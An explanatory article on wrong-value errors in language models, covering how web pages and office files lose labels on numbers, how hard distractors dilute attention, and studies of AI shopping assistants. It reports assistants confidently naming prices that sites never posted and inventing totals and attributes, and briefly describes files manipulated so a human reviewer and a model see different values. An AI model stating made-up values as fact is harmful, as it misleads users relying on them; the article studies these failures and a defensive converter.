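# How irrelevant context leads language models to give the wrong value

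## What it means to take the wrong value from a context

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its context is all the text it receives before it writes an answer, including the question, any instructions, documents, results from tools such as a web search, and earlier turns of the conversation. People often use these models to look up a single value in a document, such as a price, a date or a dose. The value the question asks for is the target value. Sometimes the model gives a different value instead, which is a wrong-value error. The wrong value may well appear elsewhere in the same context.

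Suppose an online shop's page for a router shows a crossed-out list price of $249 beside the current price of $199. The page also includes an advertisement for another product at $89, a specification listing firmware version 2.49, and 1,204 customer reviews. If someone gives the page to a model and asks what the router costs now, the right answer is $199.

The invented page is, if anything, tidier than a real one. *Extending ChatGPT with a Browserless System for Web Product Price Extraction* (Lloret-Gazo, 2025) describes a program that collects every fragment of a shop page's code that might hold a price, then discards bad candidates with hand-written rules. A page selling one lemon cake for $125 yielded 149 fragments. One was a "SAVE 10%" amount of €12.80, which was removed by a rule that discards any fragment containing the word SAVE. Numbers are easy to find on such a page, but *Web Price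 Extraction* (Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo, 2026) identifies the hard part as working out whether each one is a price, a weight, a rating or a quantity.

### Five wrong answers

A model could go wrong on the router page in at least five ways.

- It could answer $89. That is a real and current price, but for another product.
- It could answer $249. That is the right product, but the price no longer applies.
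- It could answer $2.49, taking the firmware version for an amount of money. The digits are on the page; the dollar sign in front of them is not.
- It could do arithmetic on numbers that have nothing to do with each other, for instance subtract $89 from $249 and answer $160.
- It could answer $179, which appears nowhere on the page and follows from nothing on it.

Someone who checks these errors by searching the page will not find "$179" and will become suspicious, but they will find "$249" and may conclude that the model read the page correctly.

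Models make the same mistakes with financial filings, where much more is at stake than with a router. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and sorted the errors into thirteen types. On questions that compared companies, models were prone to confusing one company with another, which is the same kind of error as answering $89. When questions followed a single company over several years, models were prone to mixing up periods, much like answering $249.

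### Hallucination and faithfulness

Whether these answers are hallucinations depends on the definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries widened it to include any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, many people began using it for any fluent but factually wrong text. There is still no agreed definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Under their proposed definition, a model that answers "$249" without hedging is hallucinating, while one that answers "$249, but I'm not sure" is expressing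 uncertainty, which they count separately.

Much of the confusion comes from treating two standards as one. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual hallucination, where an answer departs from established knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, where it is inconsistent with the context provided. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers Paris, the answer is true but still a hallucination, because the question was about the document. If the shop cut the router's price to $189 this morning and the model has yesterday's copy of the page, the answer $199 is faithful to the page but false.

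The answer "$249" is unfaithful to the page even though the model copied it character for character. Faithfulness applies to claims rather than bare numbers, and in reply to this question, "$249" means "the router costs $249 now". The page gives $249 as the router's list price and contradicts the claim that it costs $249 now.

Liu and colleagues define this formally. They break an output into factual claims and specify a reference world W, which determines what is true, and a conflict policy P, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A function T marks each claim c, given the input x, as true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) is false for at least one of its claims. If the router page is the reference world, all five wrong answers are hallucinations because each is a false claim about the current price, whether the model copied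 the price, as with $89, or made it up, as with $179.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the choice of W and P. In one of the paper's examples, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that reply a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not. For the shop page, it is fairly obvious that the sensible policy is to let the page override any price the model learned in training.

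If the page had only the old $249 price and the advertisement, with no current price, the claim that the router costs $249 now would be unknown rather than false. Liu and colleagues would not automatically count it as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues would be more inclined to, because their definition includes content that the input does not support. On either view, the answer is unfaithful in the sense that nothing in the context supports it.

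Other authors reserve "hallucination" for invented content, which greatly changes the counts. In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) ran twelve variants of extraction tools over 200 papers to collect bandgaps, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity. They counted 265 hallucinations, where the material or value was absent from the paper. In another 461 cases, the number was in the paper but was not a bandgap, which is the firmware error. In 14 cases, a tool had swapped the values of two or more materials. Most of the language models date from 2023 and 2024, and the oldest, a Llama 2 model, invented content very often.

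Newer models seem to invent less, at least when extracting text. In *ConstructCIE*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract the causes of accidents from 530 construction site reports. They also count text as hallucination only if it matches nothing in the report. For two Qwen3.5 models, 2.0% to 3.7% of the errors were hallucinations by this definition. Another 43% to 53% were real passages that human annotators hadn't marked, and 6% to 19% were passages the annotators had marked under a different heading. For a small, older Llama model, invented text made up 87% of the errors in one of the two set-ups. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often each model was wrong, and the models were extracting phrases rather than prices. Still, judging the Qwen models by hallucinations alone would make them look far more accurate than they were.

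Summaries show a similar split. Annotators for *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by an earlier generation of models. Among the stronger models, 83% of the hallucinations came from mishandling the text provided and 17% from bringing in an outside fact. *HALoGEN*, though, uses the word "hallucination" for both kinds of error.

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". That term fits $179 fairly well. It fits $249 badly, because the model didn't make that value up, and it is awkward for $160, which is a new number derived from values on the page. "Wrong-value error" covers all three, whether or not they count as fabrication.

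### How a model produces a number

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Depending on the model, "249" may be one token or several. To choose the next token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

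Suppose a model has written "The router costs $", and each price is a single token. If "199" has a logit of 5 and "249" has a logit of 3, then "199" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "249". If something in the context raises the logit of "249" by 2, the two prices become equally likely, even though the logit of "199" has not changed. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a correct token can lose probability merely because a competitor has gained.

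Information from the page reaches the model's prediction through attention heads, which are components of the transformer, the standard design for language models. At the position where the model is about to write, a head scores every earlier token. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) write the score as q·k/√d, where q is a list of numbers computed at the current position, k is a list computed at the earlier token, and d is the length of each list. A second softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights and passes it on. Because the total is fixed, weight on the advertisement leaves less for the current price.

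Often a system adds the page to the context automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and puts them in the context before the model answers. If a customer asks a shop's AI assistant about the router, the context might hold the router's page, the page for last year's version and a buying guide. The search selects text that resembles the question, so the other passages it returns are likely to resemble the right one.

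### Kinds of context

Recent research sorts the material in a context by its relation to the question. Kukreja and colleagues say it is now standard to distinguish five kinds, which they illustrate with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The last column below adds a counterpart for the router.

| Kind | What it contains | Example for Germany | Counterpart for the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | The answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | The router now costs $199. |
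| Counterfactual | A false rival answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | The router now costs $229. |
| Related | The same sort of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." | The advertised product costs $89. |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement on an unrelated subject | "Computers are useful." | Tomatoes need sun. |
| Random | A stray word or short string | "Calculator." | Teaspoon. |

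Earlier work tended to call any context without the answer "irrelevant", a usage that Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider too broad in *Llama See, Llama Do*. For the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of", it would cover "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia" and "Greece is in Asia", since none of them contains the information needed to answer correctly. Yet these sentences might sway a model in very different ways. Related context can even help, because it shows what kind of answer is expected.

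Papers still differ in what they call a counterfactual. For Kukreja and colleagues, it is a false statement about the thing in the question. For Niu and colleagues, it is a false statement about something related, such as a claim that bananas are green on the inside, placed before a question about mangoes. For Ming and colleagues, it is a passage that contradicts common knowledge, such as one arguing that wood is magnetic. A router's price isn't common knowledge, so Kukreja and colleagues' sense is the useful one here.

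Research on long contexts often sorts distractors by difficulty. A distractor is text that does not contain the answer and may lead the model away from it, while the passage with the answer is the gold passage. To get hard distractors, Gao and colleagues ran a keyword search of Wikipedia using the question, then removed any passage that a second model found to contain the answer. Their random distractors are arbitrary Wikipedia passages, and their easy ones repeat filler like "The grass is green. The sky is blue."

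Related and counterfactual context both count as hard distractors, since both resemble the gold passage. A random distractor corresponds to *irrelevant* context in the five-part scheme, because an arbitrary Wikipedia passage is still coherent prose. Random context in the table is just the word "Calculator", which is much more unusual in a prompt. Findings about "random" text in one paper therefore may not apply to "random" text in another.

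The old price of $249 does not fit the five kinds very well. It is a true statement about the right product, so it is neither counterfactual nor, strictly, related. It is clearly a hard distractor, because it is for the same product, in the same currency and in nearly the same place on the page as the answer. Most of these experiments build a context from separate passages, some golden and some not, but on the shop page the answer and everything that competes with it are in one document. A system that keeps or drops whole documents could not remove the $249 without also losing the $199.

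## How web pages and documents lose the labels on their numbers

A shopper can tell the router's two prices apart because $249 is crossed out and $199 is in large type beside the picture. A model that receives only the page's text gets both prices without this formatting.

### From the page to the text

A web page arrives as HTML, which is text with tags in angle brackets that mark headings, table cells and so on. Part of the router page might look like this:

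```
<h1>Home router</h1>
<span class="p1">$249</span> <span class="p2">$199</span>
<div class="promo">Wi-Fi extender <b>$89</b></div>
<td>Firmware</td> <td>2.49</td>
<p>1,204 reviews</p>
```

A browser builds a tree of elements from the tags, applies the shop's stylesheet, runs any scripts and draws the result. Here the stylesheet puts a line through everything in class "p1" and a box around everything in class "promo". The HTML holds only the class names, which the shop's developers made up.

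Programs that pass pages to language models often skip the drawing. They delete the tags, scripts and styling and write out the remaining words in the order of the code:

```
Home router
$249
$199
Wi-Fi extender
$89
Firmware
2.49
1,204 reviews
```

The line, the type sizes, the box around the advertisement and the distance between the advertisement and the router's picture are gone, so only the neighbouring words are left to identify each number. They still help identify 2.49, which follows "Firmware", and $89, which follows the extender's name, but $249 and $199 are now just two dollar amounts on consecutive lines. A reader might guess that the higher one is the old price, but the two amounts could as easily be the prices of two sizes, or the price without and with a subscription.

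Conversion can even separate a value from the words that were next to it on the page. If the shop builds its specifications as two separate columns, the converter may write out all the names and then all the values, which leaves 2.49 several lines away from "Firmware". If the advertisement comes before the price in the page's code, the advertisement's $89 becomes the first amount after the router's name.

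The main reason to convert web pages to text is size. In *Cross-Domain Web Information Extraction at Pinterest*, Farag, Halina and colleagues (2025) report that the average page in their test was 477 kilobytes as HTML and 19 kilobytes as text. Keeping the HTML wouldn't necessarily preserve the line through a crossed-out price. Shops cross out prices in many ways, and a program that has only the code must work out from the stylesheets and scripts what a browser would display.

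Many shops load the price with a script after the rest of the page, so a program that fetches only the initial HTML misses it. Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo describe product pages where the previous price stays on screen, greyed out, until the server responds to a shopper's click. A program that reads the page before then takes the old price, and nothing in the text it collects shows that the price was about to change.

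### Pinterest's test of price extraction

Pinterest displays product prices taken from thousands of shops' websites, so it has a reason to measure how often software picks the right price. Its staff labelled the prices, titles and other details on 3,322 pages from 2,340 domains. They used 2,105 pages for training and 1,217 pages from other domains for testing.

Farag and colleagues address the lost labels with a format they call Visual Page Representation. It has an entry for every visible piece of text, which records the text's position, width, height, font size and whether it is struck through. Images and links also have entries. On the router page, the format would mark $249 as struck through and $199 as not. It averages 32 kilobytes a page, less than twice the size of plain text.

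The team gave this representation to a small XGBoost classifier, which combines many simple decision trees. A program first collects every piece of text with a currency symbol and a price-like number. The classifier then scores each one as a possible current price or list price, using features such as font size, strikethrough, distance from the largest image and how the amount ranks among the others on the page. If no score is high enough, the system returns nothing.

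For comparison, the team prompted three OpenAI models with plain text, with text and a screenshot, or with the new representation. The table gives precision, the share of returned prices that were correct. The paper calls the "current price" the sale price.

| Model | Input | Current price | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Text | 93.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Layout representation | 95.5% | 81.0% |
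| GPT-4o | Text | about 95% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | Text and screenshot | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Layout representation | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| o1 | Text | about 95% | 86.1% |
| o1 | Text and screenshot | 95.5% | 85.8% |
| o1 | Layout representation | 95.6% | 90.5% |
| XGBoost classifier | Layout representation | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The team also ran GPT-4o mini with screenshots, but its published figures are almost identical to o1's, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

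Given only the text, the models got the current price right about 19 times in 20, which is better than you might expect from the router example. One reason is that only 21% of the pages had a list price, so most had no crossed-out amount to confuse with the current one. The paper doesn't break the errors down by type of page, but if they were all on pages with a list price, the models would have gotten nearly a quarter of those pages wrong.

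The models made more errors on list prices, getting between 14% and 24% of them wrong when working from plain text. Adding a screenshot helped GPT-4o slightly but did not help o1, while the layout representation raised o1's accuracy from 86.1% to 90.5%. For these models, a field marked "strikethrough" seems to have been easier to use than a picture of the line through the price.

All three GPT models date from 2024, and the screenshot results in particular probably understate what current models can do. The comparison also favours the classifier, which was trained on 2,105 labelled pages from this task, while the GPT models had only instructions. Still, the classifier costs about $0.000008 a page, compared with $0.002 for GPT-4o mini with text and $0.23 for o1. Its weak point was that it couldn't tell whether a dollar sign meant US, Canadian or Australian dollars, whereas the GPT models could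 use clues such as a Canadian address.

Many shops label the price for machines in their HTML, using a standard such as schema.org, which could in principle avoid the problem. But Farag and colleagues found that these labels were often missing or contradicted what shoppers saw. Precision for the current price was about 90% with schema.org and 89% with Open Graph, another such standard, both lower than every GPT result in the table.

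### Rules that work from the markup

Older price extractors apply hand-written rules to the HTML instead of flattening the page. The program by Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo starts with every element that contains both a currency sign and a price-like number. On the router page, that requirement alone excludes the review count, 1,204, and the firmware version, 2.49.

More than sixty rules then look for signs that an amount is something other than the product's price. Some check the code, where a strikethrough tag indicates an old price and "also-like" indicates a block of related products. Others check nearby words: "was" and "RRP" suggest an old or recommended price, "kg" and "lbs" a weight, "stars" and "reviews" a rating, "qty" a quantity, and "shipping" a delivery charge. Another rule penalises the amount that appears most often on the page, because a repeated price is often part of a menu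 or shopping cart.

None of these cues is fully reliable, so each rule has a confidence score that the program learns from labelled pages:

confidence = correct discards / (correct discards + false discards)

Each rule's counts of correct and wrong rejections start at one, so its confidence starts at 0.5. In the paper's example, the "shipping" rule correctly rejects two delivery charges, and its confidence rises to 3/4, or 0.75. It then wrongly rejects "$95.79 + free shipping", where $95.79 is the product's price, and its confidence falls to 3/5, or 0.6. The program adds up the confidence of every rule that an amount triggers and discards the amount if the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the "from" and "off" rules, at 0.3 each, would discard an amount together but not alone.

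Learning the confidence scores and tuning the thresholds raised precision from 77.2% to 87.3%. But the test was small. The program returned a price for 79 pages, so the improvement was eight more correct prices.

These rules fail when a shop marks its prices in a way nobody anticipated. On the router page, the line through $249 comes from a stylesheet and the HTML has only the class name "p1", so a search for strikethrough tags would find nothing. If both $249 and $199 remained, the program would look for wording or a class name that identifies the current price. If it found neither, it would choose the most frequent amount. Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo also describe an earlier system, by Vu and Nguyen, that excluded numbers preceded by "Old price" and preferred the amount closest to the product's name in the page's tree. That system worked on 94% of the product pages at one Vietnamese shop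 and 59% at another.

Even a full page can leave the meaning of a price unclear. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) assessed offer pages from 330 online merchants for use by AI shopping agents. One check was whether a regular price shown beside a sale price states a condition of the offer. The answer was "unknown" in 185 cases when a simple program fetched the page and in 194 when a full browser did, so rendering the page didn't help. The paper attributes the unknown answers to its scoring rules, which don't settle the question. The AI assistant that judged the pages also helped write those rules. The result is weak evidence about how clear the shops' pages are, but it shows that someone has to decide what a second price means before software can label it.

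### Spreadsheets and other office files

Office files lose labels in much the same way, and researchers have tested this with current models. A spreadsheet cell stores a value and, separately, a format for displaying it. A cell that stores 1,000,000 can appear as $1,000 if the format shows figures in thousands. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, ran seven widely used text extractors on such a cell. Six returned 1,000,000. Only Apache Tika applied the format and returned $1,000.

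Formats like this are fairly common. In a sample of 917 real spreadsheets from public collections, Li found 68 in which a format materially changed a displayed value.

In a spreadsheet that isn't meant to mislead, the stored figure may well be the true one. A company that displays its accounts in thousands usually puts "in thousands" above the column, where a stored value of 1,000,000 appears as $1,000. A model that receives the heading with the stored value could read the amount as a billion dollars. Li's experiments deal with a different case, in which someone prepares a file so that a human reviewer and a model get different information.

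Besides changing how values appear, extractors can include text that a person doesn't see or leave out text that a person does. Across ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Li found 19 kinds of location where unseen text was included and 12 where visible text was left out. Ordinary files use many of these locations. Of the presentations Li sampled, 71% had speaker notes, which an audience doesn't see but many extractors include. Of the Word documents, 56% had footers, which some extractors leave out.

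To separate the effect of the extractor from that of the model, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text and asked a neutral question about it. In all ten trials, all three answered 1,000,000 when the text had the stored total and $1,000 when it had the displayed total. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the displayed total against the individual items, but the extractor had left those unscaled too, so they added up to the same figure. In another test, the extractor had dropped a footer that gave a pump's maximum pressure as 80 psi. All three models replied that the document didn't state a maximum, which was correct for the text they had received.

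The errors in these tests came from the text the models were given, which they read correctly. A stronger model can guess better which of two prices is current, but it can't recover a displayed value that the extractor left out. An evaluator who compares the answer only with the extracted text will find no error in 1,000,000.

Results for finished products depended heavily on how each one opened the file. In October 2026, Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents (AI programs that can write and run code). With the altered number format, seven of the eight were each wrong in at least nine of ten trials. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, was wrong only once. It inspected the file's internal parts and reported that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Across all five kinds of manipulated file, Antigravity was wrong in 22% of trials, while Google's chat assistant, Gemini,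 was wrong in all of them.

A converter can restore much of what is missing. Li's program, Prism, works out from the file what Excel or Word would display and gives the model that instead. On 28 further test files, the three models gave wrong answers in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 with Prism. Prism takes about half a millisecond per file, but slides and floating text boxes need a step that draws the document and reads the image, which takes about 12 seconds.

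### Prices quoted by AI assistants

An AI shopping assistant can give the wrong price for reasons other than the page's formatting. The model may have recalled an old price from training, or the assistant may have found the wrong page on the web or taken the wrong item's price from the right page. Most of the tests published in 2026 don't separate these causes, and several come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

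Toolradar, a software site, asked three assistants for the lowest paid price of 70 tools. Of the 210 answers, 43 were correct and 65% hedged or declined. Among the answers that named a price, 42% were wrong, mostly because they gave old plans. Claude, for example, put ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan at $20, the price of Plus, when a newer plan cost $8. The assistants most likely recalled the wrong prices from training, but the test can't rule out that they searched and found outdated pages.

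Other tests suggest that errors can come from the choice of page. Growth Unhinged, a newsletter, worked with the AI marketing company Profound to collect 7,600 AI answers about the prices of 100 cloud software companies in July and August 2026. The companies' own pricing pages were rarely the main source. The newsletter judged that AI systems could read the pricing pages of only 57% of the companies, which may be part of the reason.

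The most useful breakdown comes from BeSeenByAI, which sells services to make websites visible to AI systems. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes the company's test of ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, all with web search on. The company chose 136 websites that showed no price anywhere, and the assistants still named one in 78.5% of their answers. It then checked by hand 38 cases in which the assistants seemed to disagree:

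- In 17 cases, the assistants had given prices for different plans or billing periods.
- In 10, an assistant had the right company but the wrong number.
- In 6, an assistant had taken the price from another business with the same name.
- In 4, the figures were effectively the same, and in 1 the company had made an error in its own data.

In the largest group, each price may have been real, like the router's old price or the extender's price. These proportions can't be applied to ordinary shops because the sites showed no price. When the price was clearly visible, the assistants disagreed roughly one-sixth as often.

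The same news report covers a test by Product.ai in which 85% of 913 answers gave the current listed price. The median error among the wrong answers was $300. The report doesn't explain where the wrong prices came from.

Questions that need a calculation seem harder. CostBench's *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?* checked the prices given by a model with web search against CostBench's own records. The monthly price matched for 89 of 110 products, but the cost for a team of 25 matched for only 37, and invented team totals were the most common failure. Some mismatches came from mistakes in CostBench's records, so the model's real accuracy may be a little higher.

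A model can have the right page and still pick the wrong item. In *From Static to Intelligent*, Cavero, Alonso and Ruiz-Cortés (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the HTML of pricing pages for 30 software services and asked it to list the subscription plans. It found every plan, but it also listed optional extras as plans and included plans for other products on the same page, such as FigJam plans on Figma's page. Average accuracy was 64.3%. The model had the markup that a text converter would have deleted, but it still made the mistake that would give $89 for the router.

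Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, but the problem persists. *AgenticShop* (2026) tested systems that search for products to suit a particular shopper. Some gave a valid link to a product but the wrong price, and described items as within budget when they cost too much. The paper gives no count of these errors.

Errors look much rarer when the price comes from a shop's catalogue. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) checked what eight shopping agents said about prices, quantities and totals against catalogue and shopping-cart data. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B got about 3% of these statements wrong, which was typical of the group. The same two models invented product attributes at rates of 24% and 25%. A catalogue normally ties each price to one product, which probably explains much of the difference from the web tests.

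None of these studies measures how often a language model mistakes a version number for a price. The closest evidence comes from Ning and colleagues, who found that tools for extracting data from materials science papers often returned a number that appeared in the paper but measured a different property. Pinterest's classifier and Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo's rules largely avoid the mistake because they consider only numbers with a currency sign. A language model reading plain text isn't limited to those numbers, so it could return $2.49 as the router's price.

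## How distracting passages compete for a model's attention

Even when the text keeps its labels, the model has to find the right passage. The context may hold many passages besides the router's page, and each attention head divides a fixed amount of weight among all of them. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for the share of this weight that the right passage receives when some of the distractors are hard, then measured the formula's quantities in working models.

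### The gold passage's share

When the model is about to write the price, the softmax in an attention head gives each earlier token a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its attention score. For simplicity, we assume that all tokens in a passage have the same score. A distractor's margin is the gold passage's score minus its own, so a distractor with a smaller margin competes more strongly. At a margin of 1, each distractor token gets about 37% of the weight of a gold token.

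Adding up the weights and dividing by the gold passage's own weight gives

gold share = 1 / (1 + R × [(1 − p) × e^(−E) + p × e^(−H)])

Here p is the fraction of the distractor text that is hard, and E and H are the margins of the easy and hard distractors. R is the total length of the distractors divided by the length of the gold passage. The 1 in the denominator stands for the gold passage, and the rest stands for the distractors. Gao and colleagues also include a term for the question and instructions, which the example below ignores because it doesn't depend on p.

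Their published formula uses the distractors' length instead of R because they treat the gold passage's length as too small to matter, but dropping it changes the result greatly. With 128,000 tokens of easy distractors at a margin of 8, the published version gives the gold passage about 2% of the attention. If the gold passage is 125 tokens long, which is typical of their experiments, the version with R gives it about 74%.

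Suppose there are 100 distractors, each as long as the gold passage, so R is 100. Suppose also that easy distractors have a margin of 8 and hard ones a margin of 2.5. Each easy distractor then has 0.03% of the gold passage's weight, and each hard one has 8%, as much as 245 easy ones combined.

| Hard distractors out of 100 | Weight of all distractors (gold passage = 1) | Gold share |
|---|---|---|
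| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 4.12 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 8.21 | 0.11 |

The gold share falls by 0.86 in total, and the first ten hard distractors cause half of that fall. At the start, the gold passage has almost no competition, so ten hard distractors with a combined weight of 0.82 nearly double the total weight. The next ten add the same weight to a much larger total, so they reduce the gold share less. Replacing the first easy distractor with a hard one lowers the gold share by 0.07, while replacing the last one lowers it by about 0.001.

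The steepness also depends on how many passages there are. With the same margins, the first tenth accounts for a little over a quarter of the loss when there are 30 distractors and 87% when there are 1,000. Gao and colleagues conclude that only the difference between the two margins affects the curve's shape. This holds only when even the easy distractors together far outweigh the gold passage, and in this example they fall far short of that.

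### Retrieval heads

The formula describes a single head, but most heads in a model do something other than look up facts, so researchers first had to find the ones that do. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. As the model wrote each word, they checked which heads gave their greatest weight to that same word in the hidden sentence. Between 3% and 6% of heads did so for at least a tenth of the sentence. They called these retrieval heads.

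Switching off about 50 retrieval heads lowered every model's score on this test to below 50%. Switching off the same number of other heads did much less harm. In one case, the hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With its retrieval heads switched off, the model gave a fluent answer about going to the beach, which appears nowhere in the text.

Wu and colleagues also looked at errors that models made with all their heads working. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. When it copied the wrong part of the text, the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong section. If the same is true of prices, $179 and $249 have different causes inside the model. However, the researchers don't report how often either pattern occurred, and the models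 they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) later chose these heads differently. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, they argue that a test of literal copying misses heads that find a passage by its meaning. Using realistic questions, they scored each head by how much attention it sends from the words of the question to the gold passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, left the model almost unable to find a hidden sentence, while switching off the top 32 on the copying measure did far less damage. Only eight heads were in both groups.

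Gao and colleagues used a version of this newer method on the same model. They used 50 questions to choose the heads and 150 others to measure the margins. The margins were about 7 to 10 for easy distractors, which were filler, and about 2 to 3 for hard ones. The average difference was 5.83, so a hard token gets about 340 times the weight of an easy one. When only a tenth of the distractors are hard, they take about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

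The difference between the margins fell from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, so hard distractors had their greatest advantage over filler when there were few of them. Gao and colleagues see this as another reason for the steep start. The margins are probably larger than they would be across the whole model, because the method selects heads that score the gold passage highly.

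### Accuracy at 128,000 tokens

Gao and colleagues tested whether accuracy follows the same curve by filling contexts of 128,000 tokens with one gold passage and a varying mix of distractors. They asked 200 questions for each mix. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for mixes of hard distractors and filler. The last column shows the share of the total drop in accuracy that came from the first tenth of hard distractors, which would be 10% if accuracy fell in a straight line.

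| Model | Question set | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Loss in first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Natural Questions | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | HotpotQA | 90.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 67% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | TriviaQA | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 32% |
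| Qwen3-Next-80B | PopQA | 98.0 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 22% |

The early drop appears in every row, but its size varies a lot. Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest and newest of the models, lost less accuracy than the others on Natural Questions, and on PopQA its decline was closer to a straight line. With 200 questions per mix, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

In short contexts, the early drop can disappear. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 89.0% of Natural Questions correctly when none of the distractors were hard, 89.5% when a tenth were hard, and 82.5% when all were hard. The formula predicts a smaller early drop at this length because the context holds only about 30 passages.

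Random text can also lower accuracy on its own. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, random Wikipedia passages lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy from 90.0% to 69.0%. Replacing all of them with hard distractors made no further difference.

### How much attention is enough

In the worked example, the gold share falls to 0.11, yet Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of Natural Questions correctly when all the distractors were hard. A model can evidently answer from a passage that gets a small part of its attention. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compares attention and accuracy in the same 126,473 trials and measures, among other things, how small that part can be.

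Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete a sentence giving the river's code. Liu surrounded the original sentence with either neutral text or other sentences in the same form. Some of these sentences gave codes for other things, and some gave a different code for the river. The five models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

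Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or better in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. Codes for other things reduced accuracy only slightly in the shorter contexts where Liu could test them separately. But when at least one sentence gave the river a different code, accuracy in those contexts fell from 97–100% to 25–52%, depending on the model.

On the router page, the extender's $89 corresponds to the code for something other than the river, and the old $249 corresponds to a second code for the river. The result suggests that the old price is much more likely to cause an error than the extender's price. But nothing in Liu's contexts shows which of the river's codes is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both distraction and real ambiguity. A flattened shop page is ambiguous in the same way, but a page that marks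 the old price is not.

Liu measured how much attention eight retrieval heads gave the right sentence. That attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while the length of the context explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right code lost almost no probability until the right sentence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, after which the loss rose steeply. Other models had different thresholds.

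If larger models behave the same way, a few hard distractors could do no visible harm until one more causes an error. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from one artificial task. Liu also didn't alter the attention to see whether the answer changed, so low attention may accompany the errors without causing them.

### Sharpening attention

The formula suggests that dividing all the attention scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, is an easy remedy because it widens every margin. At a temperature of 0.9, the margins in the worked example grow from 8 and 2.5 to 8.9 and 2.8, and the gold share with ten hard distractors rises from 0.54 to 0.61.

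Gao and colleagues changed the attention temperature in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on Natural Questions. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest this happened because the model learned to work with a temperature of 1, so changing it disrupts everything else its heads do. They didn't test that explanation, but it is plausible, since the change affects all the heads, not only those that look up facts.

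They conclude that simple adjustments made while a model is running can't solve the problem. A few months earlier, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging, though mixed, results in *DySCO*, where they tuned the temperature separately for different context lengths. With 128,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46% to 51% on HotpotQA but fell from 61% to 56% on multiple-choice questions about long texts.

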